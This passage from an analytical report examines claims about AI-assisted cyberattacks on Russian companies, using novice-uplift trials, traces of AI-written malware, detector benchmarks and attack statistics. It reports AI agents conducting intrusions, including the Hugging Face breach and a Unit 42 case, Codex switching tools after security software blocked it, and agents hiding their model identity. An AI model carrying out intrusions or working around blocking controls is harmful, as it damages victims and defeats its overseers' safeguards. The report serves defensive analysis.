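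The two analyses measured different things, though. The risk score combines signs of intent, the model's capacity to cause the requested harm, and actual or potential damage. Someone can score highly for requesting dangerous help even if they then fail to use it. Talos examined what people ended up with, which is closer to the question here, but it used only a handful of hand-picked cases. Claude also graded the users' skill from their requests and use of tools, and a model may well confuse lazy experts with beginners.

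### Experiments with novices

Case studies can't show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. Researchers have tried to measure the difference AI makes by giving it to some people but not others and setting everyone the same practice attacks.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues tested 38 novices on eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically attempt. The participants made 101 attempts, some with code written by models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Attempts with AI code got about 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Participants completed more steps with AI code in seven of the eight tasks.

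That gain is real but modest, and a second analysis of the same data was less conclusive. It found a roughly 59% chance that a person with AI code would outperform one without it, where 50% would mean no difference, and the margin of error included 50%. Weaker performers benefited most. Among people who worked under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of their gap to the top performers on average.

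The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned a larger trial from the American research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people who attempted three complete practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, some in security. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

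In the trial, AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed the attacks. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but the trial's estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

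Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and enough motivation to continue, rather than improving their performance throughout. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes a similar result in a small case study of a beginner entering hacking contests, whom an AI agent helped mainly by providing an overview and some structure. Getting started is a real obstacle, but a novice who gets past it still has much of the attack left to carry out.

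A contest run by the training company Hack The Box produced the opposite pattern. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less-skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The 72-hour contest had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty, and the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that didn't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* suggests that the resulting dataset may be the largest controlled one of its kind. But the teams weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in more than their use of AI.

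Task difficulty may explain why novices gain most from AI in some studies and experts in others. Experts would succeed at an easy task without AI, so only novices have room to improve. On a hard task, novices fail even with help, while experts may be close enough to success for AI to make the difference. The RAND trial fits this explanation, since the novices' advantage appeared on the easiest attack and nearly everyone failed the others.

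### When the agent reads its own output

Most of the RAND participants' difficulties probably came from using the models as chatbots, which left them to connect the pieces themselves. The models were also unreliable on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The institute had deliberately limited how much text the model could process, so the true task length was higher, but a complete attack takes much longer than 16 minutes.

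RAND then gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, which were available to the public in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, compared with the eight hours given to the human participants, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

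This result makes the first trial largely outdated as a guide to what a novice can do. With an agent, the attack can continue even if the user doesn't understand the output. Bi.Zone had expected attacks to fail at that point.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Both the models and the software around them had changed, so it isn't clear which mattered more. No novices took part in the second test, and RAND inferred that novices could have done the same if they could install Claude Code. One model also built on progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. These weaknesses seem unlikely to explain why almost nobody finished the harder attacks in eight hours, while an agent finished all of them in under one hour.

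RAND published this on 25 June, two days after Bi.Zone said in its English announcement that even the most advanced models couldn't make up for a lack of skill. The models could already do so on practice targets. Bi.Zone's conclusion may have been right for uncensored models and the platforms sold on criminal forums, but attackers weren't limited to those. In Guru and colleagues' analysis, 80% of the banned accounts had used Claude Code.

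Practice targets, however, contain a flaw that someone put there to be found, and no security team is watching for an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests should include defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. Against such defenders, an agent would have to judge when to wait, when to stop and whether a convenient password is a trap. A novice supervising it would not know enough to overrule a bad decision.

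An attacker who relied on AI for 90% of the work because they knew very little was a fairly weak opponent when using the chatbots of 2025. With an agent from spring 2026, the same person could be dangerous to any organisation that had not fixed a known flaw.

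## What traces does AI leave, and do they make an attack easy to detect?

The third part of Skulkin's statement was that AI leaves traces which are easy to detect. Bi.Zone later backed this part with a case of its own, involving Forbidden Hyena, a hacktivist group the company first noticed in early 2025.

### The scripts on Forbidden Hyena's server

In its March press statement, Bi.Zone described three scripts from the group's command server as obviously AI-generated. Two were for Windows. The third, for Linux, downloaded and started Sliver, a security-testing program that attackers also use to control infected machines.

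Bi.Zone gave four reasons for thinking that AI had written the scripts. The code contained debug strings, which are messages a program prints so that its author can follow what it is doing. It also had many detailed comments, which are notes that explain the code to human readers, and its variables had readable names. Finally, nobody had obfuscated the code, although attackers typically obfuscate tools they write themselves.

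The attackers wanted money as well as attention. They planned to install BlackReaperRAT, a previously unknown program for secretly controlling a computer, then encrypt the victim's systems and demand a ransom. The AI-written scripts were a small, supporting part of the plan.

Bi.Zone's longer technical report, *Forbidden Hyena adopts BlackReaperRAT in AI‑powered campaigns*, is more cautious about who wrote the files, marking individual ones as only "presumably" generated by a model. These include a script that installs a compiler for the Go programming language and a compiled program that gives the attackers a remote command line. Compiling normally removes comments, so Bi.Zone must have recognised that program by something else, which it doesn't explain.

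The report covers activity in December 2025 and January 2026, so Skulkin may already have known about the case when he spoke to TASS.

Most of the other files on the server were public hacking tools, ordinary administration programs and copies of Sliver that Forbidden Hyena had obfuscated. The group therefore knew how to obfuscate code but did not obfuscate these scripts, perhaps because they were too trivial. That makes the lack of obfuscation a weaker sign of AI than the press statement suggests. The scripts are also weak support for Skulkin's conclusion that the AI available to attackers was "quite standard and primitive", because a script that installs a remote-control program would look simple even if the best model had written it.

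### Recognising AI and noticing an intruder

The Forbidden Hyena case supports the claim that investigators can easily tell AI wrote the code, but not that defenders can easily notice the attack in time to stop it. Bi.Zone found the scripts on the attackers' server and doesn't report that the scripts led anyone to notice an intrusion.

Code comments are of little use to a company under attack, because intruders mostly reveal themselves through what their code does. One of Forbidden Hyena's scripts created a new administrator account, and another installed the remote-control program AnyDesk and set a password for it. Security software can watch for both actions, which would look the same if a person had written the scripts. It can also scan a script's text, but plenty of harmless scripts are tidy, and the company's own programmers may well use AI too.

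BlackReaperRAT, which Bi.Zone doesn't attribute to AI, was probably harder to notice than any of the scripts. It read its commands from the description of a Telegram channel, so the infected computer seemed to be just visiting a popular messaging service.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) makes a similar argument from a larger collection. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and looked for them on its customers' computers. It found only 12, all of which had set off alerts. The team concluded that AI changes how attackers write code but not how the code behaves, so the usual defences still work.

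The principle is sound, but detecting 12 out of 12 samples is weak evidence for it. Seven of the 12 were versions of a single ransomware program, and at least one of the others was conventional malware posing as an AI app. Even if all 12 had been independent, software that misses about one such sample in five could still have caught them all. The data from customers' computers also ends in June 2025, before most of the attacks in this debate.

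Unit 42 and Bi.Zone also interpret debug messages in opposite ways. Unit 42 took verbose debug logging as a sign that a sample came from researchers, reasoning that no working attacker would leave it on. Bi.Zone found debug strings in scripts on a working attacker's server. Unit 42 also used other signs, such as who had uploaded a sample, but it may have dismissed some real attack tools as experiments.

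### What else gives AI away?

Other companies have found similar traces in AI-written code. *PureRAT*, a report on a Vietnam-based criminal who sends malware disguised as job offers, lists detailed comments, numbered steps and debug messages with instructions for the attacker's next step. An analyst quoted in Expel's *AI malware* looks for emojis in the comments. Expel, which sells security monitoring, considers AI-written malware easier to detect than people expect, "at least for now".

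Mistakes can also reveal the use of AI. Bitdefender examined a program that the hacking group APT36 had deployed to steal passwords from browsers. The developers had left a template placeholder where the address of the attackers' server belonged, so the program could never have sent the passwords anywhere. The placeholder is a glaring trace, but an equally glaring trace of a working attack would be much more useful to defenders.

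Some AI-written programs are also easy to notice on a network. In one ransomware case, a script called Slopoly, which IBM called "mediocre at best", reported to its server every 30 seconds. Security teams have looked for this kind of regular signal since long before language models, and it is just as visible when a person writes the program.

Records of what the attacker asked the AI to do are much better evidence than style. Trend Micro recovered the requests of an operator who ran a network of infected computers entirely by giving an AI instructions in Russian. In one request, the operator asked which machines were online, and in another, what files were on a particular doctor's PC. Such records leave almost no doubt that AI was involved, and they show how much the operator left to it. But like the sessions Talos collected, they usually come from the attacker's side and reach investigators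 late, if at all.

### How much does a tidy script prove?

How strongly tidy comments suggest that AI wrote a script depends on how common AI-written scripts are. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that investigators collect 1,000 malicious scripts, of which AI wrote 5%, and that tidy comments appear in 80% of the AI-written scripts and 10% of the rest.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scripts, AI wrote 50, of which 40 are tidy, and people wrote 950, of which 95 are tidy. AI therefore wrote 40 of the 135 tidy scripts, or about 30%. An investigator who called every tidy script AI-written would be wrong more than twice as often as right, even though AI's scripts are eight times as likely to be tidy.

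If AI had written half of all malicious scripts, about 89% of the scripts with the same comments would be AI-written. The comments therefore become a more reliable sign of AI authorship as attackers use AI more.

Bi.Zone relied on several signs, which are stronger evidence than one. If a second sign were equally informative and independent of the first, AI would have written about 77% of the scripts that showed both. But the signs Bi.Zone listed aren't independent, because a programmer who writes careful comments probably also chooses readable names, so the true figure would lie between 30% and 77%.

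A rare trace can be more useful than a common one if it seldom appears in scripts written without AI. Suppose AI wrote 50 scripts in a collection of about 1,050. Recognisable fragments of a conversation with a model survive in 20% of the AI-written scripts and in one in a thousand of the others, where someone pasted them in by accident. About 11 scripts would then contain such fragments, and AI would have written about 10 of them. Searching for the fragments would miss 80% of the AI-written scripts but would rarely flag a script written without AI.

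### The cases nobody recognises

Investigators can count only the AI use they recognise. In the example, an investigator who relied on tidy comments would miss the ten AI-written scripts without them. Every script that investigator recorded as AI-written would have tidy comments, so they could wrongly conclude that AI always leaves a visible trace.

This is a serious problem for Skulkin's claim. Bi.Zone's collection of AI-assisted attacks would consist of attacks with easily detectable traces even if most AI use left none. It would also make attackers who use AI look careless, because Bi.Zone would classify the careful ones as ordinary attackers, if it detected them at all.

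Many of the best-documented cases, including Amazon's firewall case and those in Talos's study, came to light because the attackers made mistakes. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions another campaign, in which Unit 42 could identify the model and the software around it only because the attacker had exposed session logs and configuration files.

Anthropic instead found the Chinese espionage campaign by monitoring the use of its own model, so its evidence didn't depend on the attackers leaving anything behind. But it can't see attackers who use other companies' models or run one on their own computers, and nobody else can see all the attackers who use AI either.

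Investigators who expect AI may also make the opposite error and mistake a neat human programmer's work for AI output, as with the 95 tidy human scripts in the example. Nobody knows which error is larger, because there is no collection of real attacks in which the author of every script is known.

### Tests where the answer is known

Researchers get around this by building collections of code whose origin they know. Detectors' results on these collections range from impressive to worse than guessing, depending mainly on how closely the test code resembles the detector's training code.

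Tihanyi and Cherif (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, used 50,000 programs written by 20 AI models to test whether a system could identify which model wrote a program. It was right 95.8% of the time when choosing among five models and 88.5% of the time among all twenty, where random guessing would be right 5% of the time. It still worked after they removed the comments and heavily transformed the code, so the traces a model leaves seem not to be limited to comments. But AI wrote all the programs, so these results don't show whether the system could tell AI-written code from human-written code, which Bi.Zone had to do first.

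Telling AI code from human code proved much harder in Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), *AICD Bench*, a test with two million samples from people and 77 models. The researchers trained detectors on short solutions to programming problems and scored them from 0 to 1, counting both missed AI code and false alarms. The detectors averaged 0.63 on code of the same kind, 0.42 on code in programming languages they hadn't seen, and about 0.20 on research code and general-purpose software. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole.

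All the detectors misclassified certain human-written samples as AI-written, but no AI-written sample was misclassified by all of them. Orel and colleagues examined the misclassified human samples and found that they differed from the human-written code used to train the detectors, but weren't particularly machine-like. Malware also differs from ordinary code, so a detector trained on ordinary code might well attribute malware to AI too often.

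Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) tested detectors on code from models left out of their training. One scored 0.92 on code from GPT-4o, but the detectors did worst on code from Llama and o3-mini. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven detectors made for prose, and all of them had serious difficulty with code.

*From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful figures for an investigator because it fixes the false alarm rate first. The researchers tested their detector on 11,773 files that AI had written or changed and 2,541 that people had written alone. With false alarms held to 1% of the human files, the best version caught about 48% of the files involving AI. The false alarm rate was also low outside the test set, between 0.55% and 0.81% on 19,445 files from software projects created before 2022.

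Such a detector would flag about 24 of the 50 AI-written scripts in the invented set of 1,000, along with 9 or 10 of the others. About 72% of the flagged scripts would be AI-written, a big improvement on using tidy comments alone, but the detector would miss more than half of the AI-written scripts.

Files that AI had written from scratch were far easier to recognise than files in which it had filled gaps in someone else's code. Attackers who know some things and ask a model for the rest would produce mixed code, which would be harder to recognise. When Xu and colleagues excluded comments from the analysis, the share that a simpler version of the detector caught fell from 47% to 21%, so it was sensible for Bi.Zone to look at comments.

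Xu and colleagues call their own results an upper bound on what the detector would achieve in practice. They also used ordinary software, as did Orel and colleagues and Tihanyi and Cherif. A good malware analyst may do better than any of these detectors by comparing a script with the same group's earlier work and noticing a sudden change of style. Bi.Zone doesn't say whether it made such a comparison for Forbidden Hyena. Its judgement about those scripts is probably right, because several signs point to AI and AI seems to have written them entirely, which makes them the easiest kind to recognise. But the research gives no reason to think that AI's part in an attack is easy to detect in general.

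### The behaviour of an agent

An AI agent that runs commands inside a victim's network also leaves a record of its behaviour, which the victim can see without access to the attacker's server. The most obvious part of that record is the agent's pace. The security company LimaCharlie says people work slowly and irregularly, pausing to think, while ordinary scripts run fast, with perfect regularity, and tend to stop when something unexpected happens. Agents are faster than people but can change course.

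An intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed other signs. According to Elastic, a security company that analysed the public accounts, the AI agent repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes within seconds, and followed skilful steps with malformed or pointless commands. A person might occasionally do either, but would seldom forget that an exploit they had just written had worked.

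Elastic recommends using these signs to help interpret other alerts, and advises against blocking activity based on them alone. One reason is that harmless agents behave in similar ways. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of alerts in June that AI programming assistants set off on customers' Windows computers. More than half of the blocked activity, measured by the number of machines, involved access to stored passwords and similar data.

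In one example, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download the programming language Python from its official website. Security software blocked the Windows tool it was using because attackers often use that tool too. Codex tried several variations, then switched to another tool that attackers also favour. Sophos points out that such persistence used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. It still shows that something is adapting to obstacles, but that may now be an employee's AI assistant, so persistence, like tidy scripts, has become weaker evidence of an attack.

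Decoys avoid much of this problem. A decoy is a fake service that no employee has reason to use, so any visitor is suspicious, human or not. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that also help identify the visitor. One offers valuable passwords but first requires a written explanation of each request, then compares the wording with samples from known models. It also requests the agent's model name during the connection process, and agents often give it.

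The system picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test, it identified the software around the model 92% of the time from four candidates. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the names no longer helped identify the model, but the agents' writing still did. This is some of the best evidence for Skulkin's claim, because a single trap can both warn the defender and identify the AI. But the defender has to set the trap in advance, the agent has to trigger it, and the right model has to be among the candidates.

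In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion but that the company didn't know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done it during an internal test.

### When the attack outruns the response

A trace helps stop an attack only if someone acts on it soon enough. Suppose an alert goes off ten minutes after a break-in, an analyst reads it an hour later, and cutting off the intruder takes another 20 minutes. The defender needs 90 minutes in all. That is fast enough to stop an intruder who takes two days to reach the important files, but one who takes half an hour will finish before anyone reads the alert, even though the trace was just as easy to detect.

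As Coker (2026) reported in *Microsoft*, the company's annual security report for 2026 warned that AI had cut some tasks after a break-in from days to minutes. These tasks include finding passwords, moving through the network and copying data out. Microsoft added that none of the methods were new, which fits Unit 42's view that existing defences can recognise them. Microsoft sells AI-based defences and recommends them in the same report, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. Still, if the warning is even roughly right, a defence that depends on a person reading every alert will often be too late.

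The Hugging Face intrusion shows that detection can succeed and still come late. The company's AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in, but the intruder moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face evidently thought it needed to respond faster, and afterwards it changed its alerts so that a serious one would summon a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

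Software that blocks suspicious activity automatically can keep up with an agent, as it did with Codex's downloads. But it will sometimes block legitimate work, and will do so more often as employees use agents more. A company can accept such mistakes more easily if the software blocks only a few dangerous actions, such as creating an administrator account, than if it blocks everything that looks like AI.

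Traces found too late to stop an attack are still useful. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and worked out within hours which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, so it knew what to replace. It could also separate real damage from decoy activity. This work depended far more on the long record the agent had left than on identifying the intruder as an agent.

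## How common were AI-assisted attacks in Russia?

Bi.Zone said that less than 1% of attacks on Russian companies in 2025, the period Skulkin was probably talking about, were AI-assisted. It gave this figure in the same March 2026 announcement that described the scripts on Forbidden Hyena's server. Attacks in which AI did close to 90% of the work must have been rarer still.

In June, Bi.Zone added that AI-assisted targeted attacks had risen by 93% in 2025 and then tripled in early 2026. A targeted attack is aimed at a chosen organisation, unlike spam or mass scanning. If the total number of attacks held steady, a share below 1% would still be below 3% after tripling, and the share in 2024 would have been below about 0.5%.

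The total number of attacks probably rose. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the Russian security company Solar confirmed more than 17,000 incidents at Russian companies in the first half of 2026, up 17% on a year earlier, and recorded 742,000 suspected incidents, up 40%. The 3% ceiling would fall to 2.6% if attacks in general grew by 17%, or to 2.1% if they grew by 40%.

The ceiling could also be too low. Bi.Zone doesn't say which months "early 2026" covers or what it compared them with. Suppose AI use grew steadily during 2025 and reached 1.5% of attacks by December, with an average below 1% for the year. If the number then tripled from its December level, the share would be 4.5%. The June announcement also doesn't limit its figures to Russia, so the two sets of attacks may differ.

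### How few cases can make a 93% rise?

Bi.Zone did not publish the number of attacks, but the 93% rise implies a minimum. The smallest whole numbers that give this rise are 14 and 27, so Bi.Zone must have counted at least 27 AI-assisted targeted attacks in 2025, assuming it compared attack counts for two full years. If all of them hit Russian companies, a share below 1% would mean it counted more than 2,700 attacks altogether.

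The real numbers may be far larger, but if they were close to the minimum, the whole increase would be only 13 cases. Analysts who had learned to recognise AI-written scripts during 2025 might find 13 more even if attackers had changed nothing.

Bi.Zone doesn't explain how it recognised AI in the attacks it counted. The code features that revealed Forbidden Hyena's use of AI wouldn't help identify a phishing email written by a model. Bi.Zone's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026), the page that presents its forum study, describes how the company examined posts but not how it counted attacks. The 1% figure is best read as the share of attacks in which Bi.Zone noticed AI, and the true share was probably higher.

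The growth rate is easier to believe because the American security company CrowdStrike reported a similar increase. It found that attacks by AI-using attackers rose 89% in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. But CrowdStrike's analysts may also have been getting better at spotting AI, so the agreement is not conclusive.

### The 5.6% that Vedomosti reported

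Much larger numbers appeared in October 2026, when the business newspaper Vedomosti reported that AI attacks on Russian companies' websites had become more frequent. The news site Vesti summarised the article and credited the research to Positive Technologies, Bi.Zone and the cloud provider Cloud.ru. By its account, AI's share of all network threats had risen from 1.1% in the second quarter to 5.6% in the third, or 1.7 million attacks. Security systems had also reacted 31 million times to suspicious requests connected with AI.

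The numbers in the summary contradict one another, although next to Bi.Zone's figures they seem to show a steady climb from under 1% to under 3% and then to 5.6%. If 1.7 million attacks were 5.6% of all network threats, there would have been about 30 million threats in total. But the 31 million alerts concerned AI alone, so AI would have been behind practically all the threats rather than 5.6% of them.

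Positive Technologies clarified this the next day in a post on its investor blog. The company's software recorded 31 million events with signs of AI in the third quarter, up from 19 million in the second. Attempts to exploit a flaw made up 5.6% of those events, up from 1.1%. The percentage therefore describes what the AI-marked requests were trying to do, not AI's share of all attacks.

The 1.7 million were exploitation attempts, up roughly eightfold from about 0.2 million in the previous quarter (1.1% of 19 million). Vesti's headline gave the rise as fivefold, which is how much the percentage grew. The coverage understated the growth in attempts and attributed to AI a share of all attacks that nobody had measured.

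All these figures match the ones Positive Technologies published itself, so they shouldn't be read as a new measurement by Bi.Zone.

### What is an AI-marked event?

The events come from PT AF Cloud, a Positive Technologies service that protects customers' websites. According to the security news site SecurityLab, the company searched anonymised data from April to September for requests with "explicit AI markers". An event is a request that set off the software. One attacker working through a list of known flaws can cause thousands of events in an hour without breaking in, so 1.7 million attempts may have led to very few break-ins, or none.

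Most of the requests used old methods. About 59% of the detections involved SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. Another 24% were path traversal, or requesting files outside the folders the site is supposed to show, and 10% tried to make the server run a system command. AI made these existing methods easier to try on many sites.

It is less clear what the other 94% of AI-marked events were. Pavel Parkhomets, who manages PT AF Cloud, described a shift from fairly harmless AI crawlers, which collect web pages, to tools that behave more like vulnerability scanners. Some of the 31 million events may have come from crawlers. In December, CNews repeated the 65% growth figure but called the requests malicious, a stronger term than Positive Technologies' own "security events".

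Positive Technologies reported that the total number of security events grew by 12%, but didn't give the number itself. Since AI-marked events grew by 65%, their share of the total must have grown by almost half (1.65 / 1.12 ≈ 1.47). If the other events didn't decline, that share was at most about 18% in the second quarter and 27% in the third, because 65% growth in a larger share would have raised the total by more than 12%. The share could have been far lower.

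The growth was also uneven. Compared with July, August had 3.8 times as many AI-marked events and September almost three times as many. Dividing the quarter's 31 million events in those proportions gives about 4 million in July, 15 million in August and 12 million in September. The August jump looks so steep partly because July was well below the second quarter's monthly average of about 6 million.

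Positive Technologies suspects the peak was a delayed effect of new models, mainly Gemini 3.5 in May and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, which attackers would have needed time to build into their tools. That is plausible, but a single peak is weak evidence, since one persistent attacker with many targets might produce the same pattern.

Attackers can fake the markers. CNews' *Хакеры атакуют российские компании под прикрытием ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Claude* (2026) reports that in September Solar found hackers disguising malicious requests as traffic from ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other well-known AI services, presumably hoping that websites would let them through. A count of AI markers could therefore include attacks that involved no AI and miss those by AI agents that passed for ordinary browsers. Nobody has published an estimate of either error.

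### Where does InfoWatch's 16% come from?

In September 2026 the Russian security company InfoWatch said that about 16% of incidents and successful network break-ins worldwide involve AI tools. CNews reported that InfoWatch based its study on a review of global trends, so it provides little information about Russia.

IBM (2025) had published the same percentage fourteen months earlier. It found that attackers had used AI tools in 16% of the breaches it studied, mostly for phishing or deepfakes (faked recordings or images of real people). IBM is a likely source for InfoWatch's number, though the match could be a coincidence.

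If InfoWatch did take the 16% figure from IBM, the figure was already out of date. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), released in July, reported a share of 25%, a 56% increase over the previous year. IBM evidently calculated that increase from its earlier 16% figure, since 16% increased by 56% is almost exactly 25%.

IBM's numbers depend heavily on what the victims know. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* drew on information from executives, security staff and other managers, and described the attackers in 16% of breaches as "reportedly" using AI. A finance director will remember a call from an AI imitation of the chief executive, but is unlikely to know whether a model wrote the malware. The 2026 edition covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million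 Dollars*, so one in four is at most about 150 organisations.

Many of those cases were very different from the attacks Skulkin described. Deepfake impersonation made up 45% of the AI-enabled attacks, AI-enabled malware 19% and phishing 17%, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). If those proportions apply to the whole sample, AI-enabled malware played a part in about 5% of malicious breaches. That is much closer to Bi.Zone's range than 25% is, though the samples are still very different.

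InfoWatch also reported that attackers use AI in 86% of phishing attacks. This figure and the 16% probably come from different studies, one of phishing attacks and one of breaches. It is hard to see how both could describe the same incidents, because if phishing made up more than 19% of them, AI-assisted phishing alone would push AI's overall share above 16%.

The trade publication ComNews also reported from InfoWatch's study that traffic from malicious AI bots had risen by 187% in a year, and traffic from autonomous AI agents almost 80-fold. A few busy programs can multiply traffic, so these increases don't necessarily mean that attacks became more common. ComNews also claimed in its headline that one in six break-ins was beyond human control, but an attacker who uses an AI tool for one email still controls the attack.

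### Banks and state-aligned groups

In Russia, the security company Spikatel found that attackers had used AI in about 16% of attacks on the financial sector between January and April 2026, according to www1.ru's *AI Goes Dark Side* (2026). Attacks on the sector as a whole had risen 28% in a year.

Spikatel's share is more than five times the 3% maximum from Bi.Zone's figures for roughly the same months. Both could be right, because banks attract fraudsters who use AI to write messages and imitate voices, and a count that includes such fraud will show far more AI use than a count of intrusions into company networks. The article doesn't explain how Spikatel recognised AI, so the comparison is hard to take further.

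Sergey Zorin, a deputy chairman of Tsifra Bank, was more cautious. He said that AI-assisted attacks were not yet widespread in 2026 but had become "more elegant" and harder to detect. His point about detection contradicts Skulkin's remark about easily detected traces, at least for fraud.

The security company F6 reported that it had seen mostly isolated cases of AI automation in 2025 but was recording attempts daily in 2026. In October, it reported that at least nine state-aligned groups had used AI tools in targeted attacks on Russian companies in 2026, including GOFFEE, PhantomCore and Eagle Werewolf, according to CNews. F6 said people ran these operations and used AI as a tool at various stages.

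Nine groups could have carried out nine attacks or several hundred. F6's count is still useful because it covers the most capable attackers, and investigators are most likely to miss their use of AI. It also fits Positive Technologies' view that professional state-aligned groups were benefiting more from AI than beginners.

### Sberbank's forecast

The highest figure comes from Sberbank's Stanislav Kuznetsov, who forecast in May 2025 that around 85% of cyberattacks worldwide in 2026 would involve AI. The TASS report cites no study or method, so the number can't be traced beyond Kuznetsov. By Bi.Zone's count, the share for Russian companies in 2025 was below 1%.

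Kuznetsov's examples included phishing websites, deepfakes, new viruses and attacks that flood a site with traffic. Such a broad definition makes the 85% figure more plausible. If most attacks begin with a phishing message, and criminals write most of those messages with a model, then most attacks could involve AI in some way. Positive Technologies considers AI-written phishing a mass practice. But nobody has published a count that confirms the 85% figure, and every measured share of attacks or breaches involving AI is far lower.

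### Which figures can be compared?

The table sets out what each figure counts.

| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Result | Basis for recognising AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi.Zone | 2025 | Attacks on Russian companies | Below 1% AI-assisted | Features of the code in one case; otherwise unstated |
| Bi.Zone | 2025 and early 2026 | AI-assisted targeted attacks, country unstated | Up 93%, then threefold | Unstated |
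| Spikatel, in www1.ru | January–April 2026 | Attacks on the Russian financial sector | About 16% with AI | Unstated |
| Positive Technologies | July–September 2026 | Flagged requests to customers' websites | 31 million with signs of AI, 5.6% of them exploitation attempts | Markers in the requests |
| F6, in CNews | 2026 | State-aligned groups attacking Russian companies | At least nine using AI | Findings of F6's threat intelligence team |
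| InfoWatch, in CNews | Published September 2026 | Incidents and break-ins worldwide | About 16% with AI | Review of global trends |
| IBM | March 2025–February 2026 | Malicious breaches in 16 countries and regions | One in four AI-enabled | Mainly what the victims reported |
| Sberbank, in TASS | Forecast for 2026 | Attacks worldwide | About 85% with AI | None |

These figures aren't directly comparable because they count units of very different sizes. In its 2026 study, Positive Technologies counts a phishing campaign sent to many addresses as one attack, while its website service counts individual requests. The company could therefore report one attack or a million events for a similar amount of criminal effort. It also warns that nobody can count attacks exactly because victims don't disclose most of them.

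The choice of total matters just as much. Suppose a company recorded one AI-assisted attempt a day, or about 180 in half a year. That would be about 1% of the incidents Solar confirmed in the first half of 2026, but only 0.02% of those it suspected. Security companies' counts differ even for ransom demands posted online, which are much easier to establish than AI use. Rossiyskaya Gazeta cites Forescout's count of 4,544 claimed ransomware attacks and Flashpoint's count of 6,256 posts about victims.

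Comparing figures within one source is safer than comparing them across sources. IBM's rise from 16% to 25% and Positive Technologies' rise from 19 to 31 million each probably reflect a real change, although the victims in IBM's data may have become quicker to suspect AI and Positive Technologies' customers may have changed. It is also fair to compare the direction of figures from different sources. Bi.Zone, CrowdStrike, IBM and Positive Technologies all found growth, using different evidence. Better recognition of AI could explain some of it, but probably not all, since software that searches for fixed markers applies the same test over time.

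Bi.Zone's figure of "below 1%" is the most relevant to Skulkin's statement because it comes from his own unit and covers the year that had just ended when he spoke. By that figure, the attacks he described were rare, though increasing. The figure can't show whether AI did 5% or 90% of the work in them, because an intrusion with one AI-written script counts the same as one that an agent carried out almost alone.

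## How much of an attack has AI carried out in later cases?

In at least two attacks that became public after January 2026, AI probably did around 90% of the hands-on work. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the break-ins, so AI's share of the important decisions was much smaller. None of the investigators published a percentage, but some published enough detail to estimate one.

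### Two weeks of work in under ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an intrusion into a company's network in which a human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions. Specialised AI agents carried out the steps, shared their results and changed the plan as they went.

The attacker got in through a publicly reachable part of the company's software. AI agents then mapped the internal network, searched the company's code for passwords and took over the system that stored its administrators' credentials. The attacker also used stolen keys to run AI models on the company's account, which hid the traffic and left the company to pay for the usage. The attacker tried to plant hidden access in the company's cloud settings but failed because the company had locked those files against unapproved changes.

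The operation used more than 50 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK and took less than ten hours. On the attacker's orders, an agent left the victim an 80-page audit of the weaknesses it had exploited. Unit 42 first called the case a ransomware attack but, according to Fidelis Security, later clarified that it was an intrusion followed by ransom negotiations. The attacker may therefore not have encrypted anything.

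Unit 42 found requests to several AI models running in parallel, structured notes that agents had used to pass information to each other, and scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. The attacker also said during the negotiations that AI agents had done the work, but this is weaker evidence because an extortionist benefits from seeming formidable.

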